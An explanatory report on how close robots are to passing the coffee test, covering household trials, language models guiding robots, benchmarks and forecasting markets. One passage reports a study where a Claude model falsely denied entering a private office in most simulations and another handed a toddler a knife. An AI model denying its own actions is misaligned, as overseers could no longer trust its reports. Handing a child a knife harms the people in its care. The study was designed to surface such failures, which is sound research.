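Figure also tested a model trained without its dataset of human behaviour. That model completed only 9 percent of trials, compared with 56 percent for the model trained with the dataset. Figure's coffee video of January 2024 did not show how much its robot had learned from watching people, but in this test the human data greatly improved the robot's performance in new homes. If the company ran about 100 trials, the 56 percent would be uncertain by about ten points either way, but chance could not explain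 a gap of 47 points.

The trials also update Epoch AI's review, in which Rivière and Denain found in February no sign that Figure's tidying or dishwashing carried over to new places. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) calls the ability to use learned skills in unfamiliar homes the "holy grail" of robotics. By that standard, 30 homes is a real advance over three. However, none of the three chores requires an appliance, and a robot that failed in 44 percent of trials would fall well short of the "vast majority of homes" in which Hall expected the child to succeed.

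Another report from late 2026 is harder to assess. On 5 December, Edwards (2026), in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, reported on a video in which a humanoid prepares a burger from start to finish and then cleans up. Rivière and Denain had found only fragments of cooking ten months earlier, so a whole dish is a step forward. The video is one continuous take at four times normal speed, so it was not spliced together from separate attempts. But it doesn't show how many attempts failed first, whether someone controlled the robot remotely, or whether the robot had practised for weeks in the same kitchen.

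Two days earlier, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) had described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots. Yet according to Epoch AI's review, a robot from DYNA Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers by February. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if folding towels reliably in one laundry is treated as a different skill from folding any towel the robot is given.

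Companies are also sending robots into customers' homes. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that offers cleaning by humanoid robots. Customers sign up themselves, so a service like this could eventually produce better evidence than any trial in homes that a robot maker picked, but only if the company publishes how often the robots finish a job without a remote operator.

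### The 88 percent failure rate

Robots still fail roughly 88 percent of household tasks, according to a much less encouraging figure that circulated in April 2026. Ticong (2026) reported it in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, citing the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still at an early stage.

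The 88 percent failure rate could be right even though Figure's robots failed 44 percent of the time in new homes and Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success at folding T-shirts and shorts. A failure rate over "household tasks" is an average that depends on which tasks are included. A robot that succeeded at folding laundry 95 percent of the time and failed completely at nine other chores would have an average failure rate of about 90 percent.

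We also cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the robots were physical or simulated, or whether they had seen the rooms before. Testing in simulation could shift the result in either direction. A simulator only approximates how water flows or cloth folds, so a robot trained on real recordings may do worse there than in a real kitchen. But a team can rehearse in a simulator as often as it likes without breaking or wearing out anything.

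For these reasons, the 12 percent figure is better read as evidence that robots cannot yet do most of what people do at home, not as the chance of getting a cup of coffee. That evidence matters more for Hall's larger argument about general learners than for any single errand.

### The best cases against the six conditions

None of these robots was trying to make coffee, so the table records which parts of the errand they have shown with other chores.

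| Condition | π0.5, April 2025 | π0.7 with the air fryer, April 2026 | Helix 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The home is unfamiliar | Yes: three real homes | Partly: a new setting, which the company had set up | Yes, according to Figure: 30 homes |
| 2. The robot finds the kitchen | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| 3. The robot finds the supplies | Not shown: the objects started in the open | No: the coach named each object | Not shown |
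| 4. The robot works an unfamiliar machine or brewing method | Not shown: no appliance | Partly: after step-by-step coaching | Not shown: no appliance |
| 5. No physical help or teleoperation | Yes, with cancelled runs left out | Partly: coached at first, then autonomous | Probably: Figure compared two trained models |
| 6. The robot serves a drinkable cup | No coffee | No coffee | No coffee |

The robots that did best in unfamiliar homes did not use appliances, and the one that used a new appliance needed coaching. Condition 3 is blank because testers put the dishes and clothes where the robot could see them. Black and colleagues say that π0.5 has little memory, and a robot without memory might search the same cabinet twice. They say more memory would help π0.5 move between rooms and remember where things are stored.

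Condition 2 is probably the easiest remaining condition to meet. Rivière and Denain rate navigation as the most mature ability of autonomous robots, because a 10-centimetre error is harmless when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. However, most robots that navigate buildings use a map, and there is little evidence from buildings that are new to them. A home is much smaller than a hospital, and a robot that enters the bathroom by mistake can turn round and try the next door, as Wozniak expected a person to do.

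## Language models as the brain of a coffee-making robot

With a person naming each step, π0.7 could cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which it could not do from a plain request. It had the movements but lacked the plan. In other experiments, a language model supplies the plan, and either a person does the handling or the task requires none. A robot that passes the coffee test needs both:

P(coffee) = P(right plan) × P(right movements, given the right plan)

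Most robot trials measure only overall success, which depends on both working out what to do and carrying it out. If a robot serves an empty cup, we can't tell from its success rate whether it misunderstood the machine or fumbled the button. When a person carries out the language model's instructions, the handling almost always succeeds, so the result mostly reflects the model's understanding. Separating the two is crude, since a robot often has to change its plan after a bad movement, but it helps to show which half of the test is harder.

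### A London flat, seen through photographs

In December 2025, a blogger in London took the role of the robot after reading a comment that robots still could not go into a new house and make coffee. The blogger sent photographs from a phone to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, and carried out its instructions. Claude had no prior information about the flat, so it had to find the kitchen and the supplies and work out how to brew the coffee.

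1. *The hallway.* Claude first chose the wrong door, and the blogger thought it had mistaken a white lab coat for a washing machine. The room was the living room. Claude then asked for "the" remaining door, although the hallway had several. Its next instruction was unclear, so the blogger walked a few steps and took another photograph, and Claude reached the kitchen from there.
2. *The kettle.* Claude mistook a saucepan for a kettle and a blue Thermos mug for a black French press. The flat did have a kettle, on a counter that Claude never asked to see.
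3. *The coffee.* Claude picked out some cocoa powder that stood next to a jar of instant coffee. It did ask for another photograph before going on.
4. *The stove.* Claude thought the pan was on the back right burner, but it was on the front one. The blogger lit the burner Claude had chosen, waited in vain for it to notice, and finally moved the pan.

The result was black instant coffee. The blogger disliked it but found it perfectly acceptable after adding milk and sugar.

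A reader of the blogger's account counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without human help. These were probably the unclear instruction in the hallway, the confusion over the kettle and the wrong burner, but the count depends on what qualifies as help. The blogger also dealt with a stiff catch on the lighter without making Claude explain it.

The reader then turned the three mistakes into a *time horizon*, a measure used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. The reader guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, including milk and sugar. Three failures in seven minutes is one failure per 2.3 minutes. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of working for *t* minutes without one is

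P(no failure) = e^(−t / 2.3)

The chance of no failure falls to one half at t = 2.3 × ln 2, or about 1.6 minutes. By the same formula, Claude would get through all seven minutes without a failure about 5 percent of the time.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the time horizon runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes, which is very wide because it rests on a single cup of coffee. The interval also leaves out some uncertainty. The seven minutes are a guess, and the failures were probably not independent, since Claude misread photographs at almost every stage. The estimate can still rule out a long horizon. If Claude's horizon had been 20 minutes, the probability of three failures in seven minutes would have been about 0.2 percent.

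It is also unclear how much of the failure was Claude's fault. The seven minutes are for a person standing in the house, whereas Claude saw only occasional still pictures. The right comparison would be a person guiding the blogger from the same photographs. Guiding someone remotely can be slow for people too. Another reader, who gives technical support for industrial equipment, once needed 20 minutes to discover that a customer's network cable was missing.

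The blogger noticed that Claude behaved as if anything it had not seen did not exist. It returned to doors it already knew about, and it settled for a saucepan when it could have asked to look around the room. A robot with a moving camera could look around easily, so better software around the model might solve much of this problem.

### Repeats with newer models

Several people have since tried the same thing in their own homes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview guided one of them to a cup of coffee without any real mistake, though the flat was smaller and tidier than the London one. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in the same flat, and the person did not finish the run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later needed only six minutes in another home, where the kitchen was next to the entrance. Its one plausible failure was that it left out the step of opening the kettle before filling it.

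Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed badly at helping a person use their own espresso machine. One of them kept pointing to a button that was not the power button. When the machine did not start, the model suggested reporting the fault to the owner, not recognizing that the person holding the phone was the owner.

These runs can't be used to rank the models, because each person had a different home and a different idea of how much to help. With one failure in six minutes, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about four minutes by the reader's formula, but the interval ranges from roughly 45 seconds to well over two hours and overlaps the one for Sonnet 4.5. Differences between the kitchens may matter more than differences between the models. Nearly all kettles work the same way, so the successful runs hardly tested condition 4, an unfamiliar machine or brewing method. The espresso machine did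 test that condition, and two strong models failed with it.

### Butter-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that has put language models in charge of real vending machines, had already run a more careful experiment, with people as a control group. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could control a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The robot's job was to deliver butter, which a person lifted off it. The model could drive, turn, take photographs, look at a map and exchange messages with people. Three people operated the same robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance.

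The team split the job into five smaller tasks and added the whole delivery as a sixth. Each model attempted each task five times. These are the completion rates for the three best models and for people:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the door | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
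| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where to | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in legs of up to 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Each model made 30 attempts, and Gemini beat Claude by a single success, so the order of the models means little. The gap between models and people is far too large to be chance, and the robot itself cannot explain it, since people did well with the same machine.

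The models failed most often at finding the way and dealing with people. On the long route, they kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even through walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60 percent to luck, because repeated failed attempts happened to carry the robot round the corner. When Claude tried to get a better view of the packages, it turned too far, turned back too far, and gave up with the message "I'm lost!" Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the butter, before anybody could have taken it.

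Some models also drove the robot down stairs. Telling them that the robot had wheels helped, but they still confused stairs with ramps, and one drove the robot over the edge while moving closer to photograph the stairs as a warning. Google had trained Gemini ER 1.5 further for reasoning about robots, but it averaged 27 percent, below the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Hall's rules require several of the skills that these models lacked. His robot has to serve the coffee in another room, where the householder may have changed seats, and letting go of a hot cup too early would spill the coffee, a worse mistake than leaving with the butter. Butter-Bench is easier than the coffee test in one respect, because its robot had a map of the building and so did not have to meet condition 2.

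All the models Andon Labs tested date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The company has also tested how well models can draw a home's floor plan. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* explains that the score compares how the rooms connect in the drawing and in the real home. A random plan gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. People scored only about 0.59 on part of the test, so a robot probably does not need to know a home's floor plan perfectly to find the kitchen.

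### Good answers in text, mistakes in a simulated room

A model can respond well to a written description of a kitchen situation and still not recognise that situation when it is in one. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, using the five latest generally available Claude models and six everyday scenarios. The project was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. When the researchers first described each situation in words, the models nearly always responded helpfully, honestly and safely. The researchers then had the same models control a simulated robot in the same situations.

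The models did much worse there, often because they failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues built the experiments to bring out failures, so these rates do not predict how often a household robot would do such things. The comparison between text and simulation is more informative because the scenarios were the same in both. A written question tells the model that a toddler is asking for a knife, whereas a robot has to notice the toddler and identify the knife from its cameras.

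The same problem applies to coffee. Any recent language model can explain how to descale a coffee machine or why nobody should hand a hot cup to a child, so a written exam about making coffee would probably overestimate a robot's chances by a lot. Fable's denials also show that testers can't rely on the robot's own account of what it did, so they would need a recording to establish whether it opened the right cabinet at once or searched the bedroom first.

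### A general-purpose model against forty robot models

Until 2026, language models mostly gave robots instructions and left the movements to other software. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces this arrangement to SayCan, a 2022 Google system. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with getting a rag, but other software had to move the arm. The next year, Google researchers trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to produce an early vision-language-action model. The Edinburgh team's coffee robot used GPT-4, which still depended on movements that people had coded.

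General-purpose models then improved quickly at the parts of robotics that resemble programming. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not work out by itself how to connect to a four-legged robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report that ten months later Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team at all the tasks the teams had completed. They add that robotics is still far from solved. In July 2026, an Anthropic team including Ilie and Freeman found that leading models completed at most 5.5 percent of a set of simulated handling tasks when they controlled the arm directly.

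OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within weeks robotics researchers were comparing it with specialised robot models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite this study and one by NVIDIA researchers as evidence that Astra has beaten the best vision-language-action models at handling objects.

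On each turn, Astra received pictures from three cameras, the positions of the arms and a description of the task. It replied with a target position for one or both grippers, and ordinary software with no learned skills worked out how the joints should move. Astra then saw the result, including how far the gripper had ended up from the target, and chose the next movement. It had up to 100 turns and was not trained for the benchmark.

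Astra completed 472 of 2,100 attempts, which is 22.5 percent. The best of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard, DM0.5, completed 19.3 percent, and a version of π0.5, which had tidied three unfamiliar homes, completed 6.9 percent. GPT-5.5 managed only 0.9 percent with the same controls as Astra. Success rates varied greatly between the five groups of tasks:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
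|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |

The comparison slightly favored the language models, because Zhang and colleagues gave them, but not the robot models, a written summary of each task and its scoring stages. The summary contained no sequence of movements, but it may account for some of a three-point lead. It is much less likely to explain why Astra succeeded on 31 percent of the open-ended tasks and DM0.5 on 2 percent.

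Astra's results on precision tasks suggest it would struggle to make coffee. It poured liquid into a cup in 2 of 50 attempts (4 percent), while the best robot model succeeded in 42 percent. In another task, Astra knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next block. It would face the same problem on a crowded kitchen counter.

Demonstrations did not help Astra. On 340 matched attempts, it succeeded 22.9 percent of the time with no example, 17.9 percent after receiving pictures and gripper positions from one successful attempt, and 12.9 percent after receiving a text description of one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an example adds little if the model already understands the task but fails to carry it out, or that Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new layout.

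Astra could, however, correct itself to some extent. Of eight tasks that it normally solved, it still solved all eight when the researchers turned the camera pictures upside down, and three when they shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 centimetres. This ability matters in an unfamiliar kitchen, where a robot's first guess about a lid or a handle will often be wrong.

### Real arms, slow thinking

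That comparison took place entirely in simulation. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots but stopped the tests after it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was injured. The trials suggested that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it performed them.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Using real tabletop arms, Astra stacked cups onto a marked one, folded a towel into quarters and folded a T-shirt. It succeeded in every attempt the paper lists, but there were only one or two per task, too few to estimate a success rate.

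Astra is also slow. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, cites tests in which the model took 18.56 seconds for each decision. At that speed, a coffee that needs 100 movements would take about half an hour. Hall set no time limit, so slowness alone would not fail the test. The article also reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece only twice, and that it took four hours and 55 dollars to put a pen in a holder.

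The delay is too long for pouring, however. If a kettle releases 20 grams of water a second, about 370 grams will come out while the model makes one decision, which is more than most mugs hold. The model cannot stop the pour in time, so a faster system has to control it.

One solution is for the language model to write a program in advance, as GPT-4 did for the Edinburgh arm, and let the program react to the sensors. With NVIDIA's ASPIRE software, the model also runs the program, looks through the recording for the cause of any failure, corrects the code and stores what worked as a skill. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), ASPIRE with Astra succeeded on 99 percent of attempts at the 80 tasks of LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark.

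Such a score comes from a setting where the robot can fail without consequences. In a stranger's kitchen, each failed attempt uses up coffee and may break a cup. A robot could still learn a lot from harmless mistakes, such as pulling a drawer that needs pushing. Hall did not say how many attempts a robot may have, and allowing many would help a program that improves with every attempt more than a robot model that does not learn on the spot.

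The other solution is to combine the two kinds of model. In one experiment described in the 虎嗅 article, a vision-language-action model proposed several movements and Astra chose among them, which raised the success rate from 5.83 to 25.83 percent without further training. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that in several studies of handling objects, systems that combined Astra with learned robot skills did better overall. In that paper's comparisons of local navigation, Astra was also the best at reaching the goal and taking an efficient path, which is encouraging for condition 2. A pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) similarly found that Astra plans well but that models made for a particular robot still move it better.

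### What a pass by such a robot would show

A vision-language-action model trained only on kitchen work could pass the coffee test without being the general learner that Hall expected. The RoboDojo team, by contrast, did not prepare Astra for their tasks. If a robot using a model without such preparation made coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, that would be much better evidence of general ability than if a robot with coffee-making in its training data did the same. A combined system would fall in between, depending on which tasks its robot skills were trained on.

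A model of this kind would also make condition 5 harder to apply. Williams notes that Astra is too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would depend on a distant data centre. This does not break the condition, because no person controls the movements. But it would look just like teleoperation to the householder, so the testers would have to inspect the connection.

Condition 1 becomes harder to verify because a general-purpose model learns from huge amounts of text and pictures, much of it from the internet. If the home was once for sale, the training data may include photographs of its kitchen. One old photograph would probably help very little, and a strict tester could choose a home that has never appeared online.

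## What forecasters were asked and what they answered

In May 2026, traders on the forecasting site Manifold put the chance that a robot would pass the coffee test by the end of 2028 at 73 percent. Two months later, Alexander Gunz of Heptagon Capital, a London investment firm, wrote in *The robot coffee test* (2026) that the median expert prediction was 2034. Much of the gap comes from the rules. The traders were betting on one documented cup of coffee, while the experts were predicting when a robot would make coffee in three unfamiliar places without a mistake.

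Manifold uses play money called mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens, so someone who thinks the event is 80 percent likely has a reason to buy at 0.73, and the price settles near a rough average of the traders' beliefs, with larger stakes counting for more. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, people enter their own probabilities and the site publishes the median. Two Metaculus questions concern related abilities. *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* covers the kitchen task from Marcus's list, and *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about whether a robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for less than $20,000.

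| What was forecast | Date of the forecast | Answer | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot passes before 2035 (Manifold) | January 2025 | 92% | 8 |
| A robot passes before 2030 (Manifold) | April 2025 | 80% | 14 |
| The year of the first pass (Manifold) | July 2025 | 38% for 2025–2027, 33% for 2028–2030 | 23 |
| A robot passes before 2029 (Manifold) | November 2025 | 56% | 18 |
| The same | May 2026 | 73% | 22 |
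| An AI works as a competent cook in any kitchen before 2030 (Metaculus) | September 2025 | 26% | 302 |
| A robot that learns from video sells for under $20,000 before 2030 (Metaculus) | July 2026 | 74% | 112 |
| Coffee in three unfamiliar places without a mistake (experts, as reported by Gunz) | July 2026 | Median 2034 | Not stated |

### One cup within 20 minutes

The four Manifold questions about robots share one set of resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is settled. For a "yes", a robot must do the following:

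1. enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen and get around autonomously, avoiding obstacles and coping with different lighting and floors
2. recognise and handle kitchen tools, appliances and ingredients
3. carry out the steps in a sensible order and adjust to the equipment it finds
4. produce a properly prepared cup of coffee within 20 minutes

Somebody must also publish a report on the robot's design and performance, including how long it took, and a scientific journal or relevant news outlet must cover the result. No outsider has to watch, so a company whose robot passed could write the report itself. It would not have to say how many attempts failed before the successful one.

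Hall did not ask for publication or a time limit, though a time limit could decide a close case. At the speed testers measured for GPT-6 Astra, a robot that consulted the model before every movement could make about 64 movements in 20 minutes, which is not many for a job that includes searching a kitchen.

The rules are weakest on condition 5, where "autonomously" applies only to getting around the home. Read literally, the condition would let a robot drive itself to the kitchen and a remote operator then work its hands. The question introduces the test as a benchmark for autonomous robots, so whoever settles it would probably reject such a run, but a trader who lost mana as a result would have grounds to object.

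Manifold's rules do not define "unfamiliar" either, and the question has already come up among the traders. One bought "yes" shares on the day a company launched a home robot, expecting a pass in 2026. In a follow-up comment, the company was accused of "fake it til you make it" because it was gathering training data in its first customers' homes. Those homes would no longer count as unfamiliar under condition 1, although the next customer's home still could.

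### Prices set by a handful of people

The market's probability for "before 2029" rose from 56 percent in November 2025 to 73 percent in May 2026. The rise is weak evidence that forecasters changed their minds, because the number of traders grew by only four, to 22, and the amount traded grew from about 1,400 to 1,800 mana. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, so one new user with a strong opinion could have moved the probability that far.

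Traders' reasons for optimism included SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind system that navigates virtual worlds. One trader thought this ability should carry over to robots. Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that average covers the whole site, and a market with 22 traders may well do worse.

The site's other coffee markets provide a check. In Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created*, traders divide their bets among seven periods that run to 2050. In July 2025 they gave 38 percent to 2025–2027 and 33 percent to 2028–2030. If the 33 percent is spread evenly over its three years, the chance of a pass is about 49 percent by the end of 2028 and 60 percent by the end of 2029. Three months earlier, the market for "before 2030" had stood at 80 percent. In a busy market, traders would have closed most of this 20-point gap by buying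 the cheaper bet, but here that would have earned them only a little play money, paid years later.

The same page shows 6 July 2030 as the expected date of a pass. This is an average, and the small chances that traders gave to the 2040s make it later. The median, the date by which they thought a pass was as likely as not, works out at early 2029. The market has no option for "never", so anyone who agreed with Wozniak's 2007 remark could not bet on it.

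One trader asked why there was such a big jump between the markets for 2029 and 2030. Taking 56 percent for a pass by the end of 2028 and 80 percent for a pass by the end of 2029, the chance of a first pass during 2029, if none had come before, would be

(0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55

Different small groups probably set the two prices at different times, since it would be odd to expect about as much from 2029 alone as from the three years before it.

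A price also goes out of date. If 73 percent was right in May 2026 and the chance of a pass was the same every month until the end of 2028, that monthly chance would be about 4 percent, and the chance of a pass by early December would be one in four. Nobody seems to have claimed a pass, so a forecaster who learned nothing else should have lowered the estimate to about 64 percent. Most forecasters would expect the monthly chance to grow as robots improve, though, which makes the first seven months without a pass matter less.

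### The missing human baseline

According to Manifold's rules, 20 minutes is comparable to the time an average person would take, but the rules cite no measurement. A user made fun of this claim in the Manifold market *Will a human be created*, which is about whether any person will pass the test before 2040. The parody replaces the robot with a person and keeps almost everything else. The user notes that no human "has been demonstrated" to pass, requires a public report on the human's "design", and calls 20 minutes "allegedly" comparable to an average person's time.

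In July 2025 the parody stood at 76 percent, with 23 traders. People can obviously make coffee in a strange house, so the missing 24 percent must come from doubts about whether anyone will write up a person's attempt, whether a journal or news outlet will cover it, and how the author, who reserves some discretion, will settle the question. Also, few people will want to tie up mana until 2040 for a small gain.

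Some of the same doubts affect prices in the robot markets, so traders may be slightly more confident in the robots than those prices suggest. The effect is probably much smaller there, because a company whose robot passed would want the publicity, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to publicise a person making coffee.

The coffee test has no human result to compare against, so it is hard to say whether a robot that fails in one home out of ten is doing badly. The nearest thing to a human time is a reader's guess of seven minutes in *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*. If that is right, Manifold's limit is almost three times as long as a person needs. Andon Labs tested people on much simpler errands in Butter-Bench, and those people averaged 95 percent. Someone who succeeded at making coffee in 95 percent of unfamiliar homes would succeed in three homes in a row only about 86 percent of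 the time.

A human baseline matters even more for a test that allows no mistakes, because nearly every human guest would fail if opening the wrong cabinet counted as one.

### The experts' date of 2034

Gunz gives the experts' version of the test in a footnote. The robot must make coffee without mistakes in three different "unstructured, unfamiliar environments", each as complex as an ordinary home. He does not say what counts as a mistake. The environments do not have to be homes, so an office kitchen or a set of rooms furnished for the purpose might qualify. In that respect the test is easier than Hall's, where the robot goes to a stranger's house.

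Gunz does not give the survey's name, the number of experts or the date they answered, so the 2034 figure is second-hand and deserves less weight than a forecast from a known panel. One possible source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and successful forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mentions that recent rounds covered robotics, but it contains no forecast about coffee, and the connection is only a guess.

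A median forecast can hide wide uncertainty. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Experts whose median for the coffee test is 2034 could likewise see a fair chance of a pass before 2030 and a fair chance of none by 2040.

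The institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. If the forecasters behind the 2034 figure had similar views about AGI, they expected a robot to pass a strict coffee test about 16 years before AGI arrives. They would then disagree with anyone who treats a pass as the arrival of AGI.

### One success and three in a row

Some simple arithmetic shows how different the two tests are. Let *p* be the robot's success rate in unfamiliar homes, and suppose for now that its result in one home tells us nothing about its result in the next. Then

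P(three in a row) = p × p × p = p³

To have an even chance of succeeding three times in a row, the robot needs a success rate of about 79 percent, because 0.79³ is about 0.5. For a 90 percent chance, it needs a rate of about 97 percent. A robot that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of three in a row.

But a team can try more than once. With *p* = 0.5, the chance of at least one clean set in ten sets of three is

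1 − (1 − 0.125)^10 ≈ 0.74

A robot that fails in half of homes has about a 74 percent chance of passing the strict test if its makers visit 30 homes and publish only the best set of three. The following table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

| Success rate per home | At least one success in ten homes | Three in a row at the first try | At least one clean set in ten sets of three |
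|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 12.5% | 74% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 97% | almost 100% | 91% | almost 100% |

The second column is close to what the Manifold traders were betting on, and the third is close to what Gunz's experts were asked about. A robot that succeeds in one home out of five will almost certainly make one good cup if its makers keep trying, but it has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row on the first try. This difference alone could account for several of the years between the two forecasts.

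Small changes in the rules can greatly raise a robot's chance of success. If the team may pick any three consecutive homes among the 30, instead of fixing its sets of three in advance, the chance for the robot with *p* = 0.5 rises from 74 to 91 percent. Picking similar homes helps even more, because the formula assumes that the results in different homes are independent. Three apartments in one new building probably have the same kitchen, so a robot that can make coffee in one can most likely do it in all three. Its chance of a clean set is then closer to *p* than to p³.

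Even in a properly run test, making coffee successfully in three homes would not prove much about a robot's reliability. A robot with a 37 percent success rate has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all three, so by the usual statistical standard the result could not rule out a robot that fails most of the time. To show a success rate of at least 90 percent by the same standard, the robot would need to succeed in 29 homes out of 29. Figure took its robots to about as many homes, and they had a 56 percent success rate with chores. A robot that made coffee at that rate would have an 18 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

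The chance of a single documented success depends more on the number of attempts across the whole industry than on the quality of any one robot. If several companies together made 100 attempts in unfamiliar homes, each with a 5 percent chance of success, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one worked. The Manifold price is therefore largely a forecast of whether companies will try.

A householder who wants coffee every morning needs a reliable robot. The reader who estimated Claude's time horizon judged that a robot butler that typically made one of Claude's mistakes "would be unemployable".

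### Cooking, prices and everyday use

Metaculus users were much less hopeful about cooking than Manifold users were about coffee, with good reason, since a competent cook has to manage many dishes in any kitchen, day after day. In September 2025 the median forecast was 26 percent and the mean 33.5 percent, so a minority of the 302 forecasters must have given much higher chances. More than ten times as many people took part as in any of Manifold's forecasts. But the Metaculus forecast predates the rapid progress of late 2026, and a new one would probably be higher.

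In July 2026, forecasters gave the question about a robot under $20,000 a 74 percent probability. The reasons users listed included Chinese mass manufacturing and the fact that many robots, including some humanoids, already cost less than that. The question requires only that the robot be on sale and able to learn new tasks from video, so one that learned to load its owner's dishwasher would qualify even if it could not do the same in a neighbour's kitchen.

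Engineers who build robots expect everyday use to take longer. SoftServe, a software company, polled 61 of its specialists, and 85 percent of the robotics engineers said robots need at least five to ten years to become an ordinary part of daily life. 24 Канал's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the poll, names specialised machines for cleaning and gardening as the likely first successes. These answers are compatible with a 73 percent chance of one good cup by the end of 2028, because robots could make coffee in strangers' homes as a demonstration for years before many people had one at home.

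### Forecasts that proved too slow

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for household robots, which he called the Humanoid Olympic Games, and demonstrated them himself. They ranged from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning a dress shirt and hanging it up. Holson expected robots to do some of the easiest within a month or two and thought the hardest might take up to a year and a half. The robotics company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robot washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog poop bag.

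Holson had picked the tasks to predict what robots would need next. He thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, as the Edinburgh team had thought pouring would. But Physical Intelligence used only cameras, mounted close enough to the fingers to show how the bread and the rubber fingertips deform. Holson has also shortened his forecast for useful home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

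Holson's challenges are good evidence that roboticists can underestimate their own field, but weaker evidence about the coffee test. Robots learn tasks like these by imitation, he says, and a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. Physical Intelligence put its average success rate at about 52 percent, which would give a 14 percent chance of three successes in a row, even on the tasks it had practised. Holson adds that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data. Robots learned to make coffee in a known kitchen as quickly as they met his challenges, but making it in an unfamiliar kitchen is one of those further steps.

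Forecasts about AI in general have also been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that someone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

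The Forecasting Research Institute had the same experience while a survey was still open. It asked its panel what time horizon AI would reach on software tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, by the end of 2026. The median answers were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed in May 2026, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a new model.

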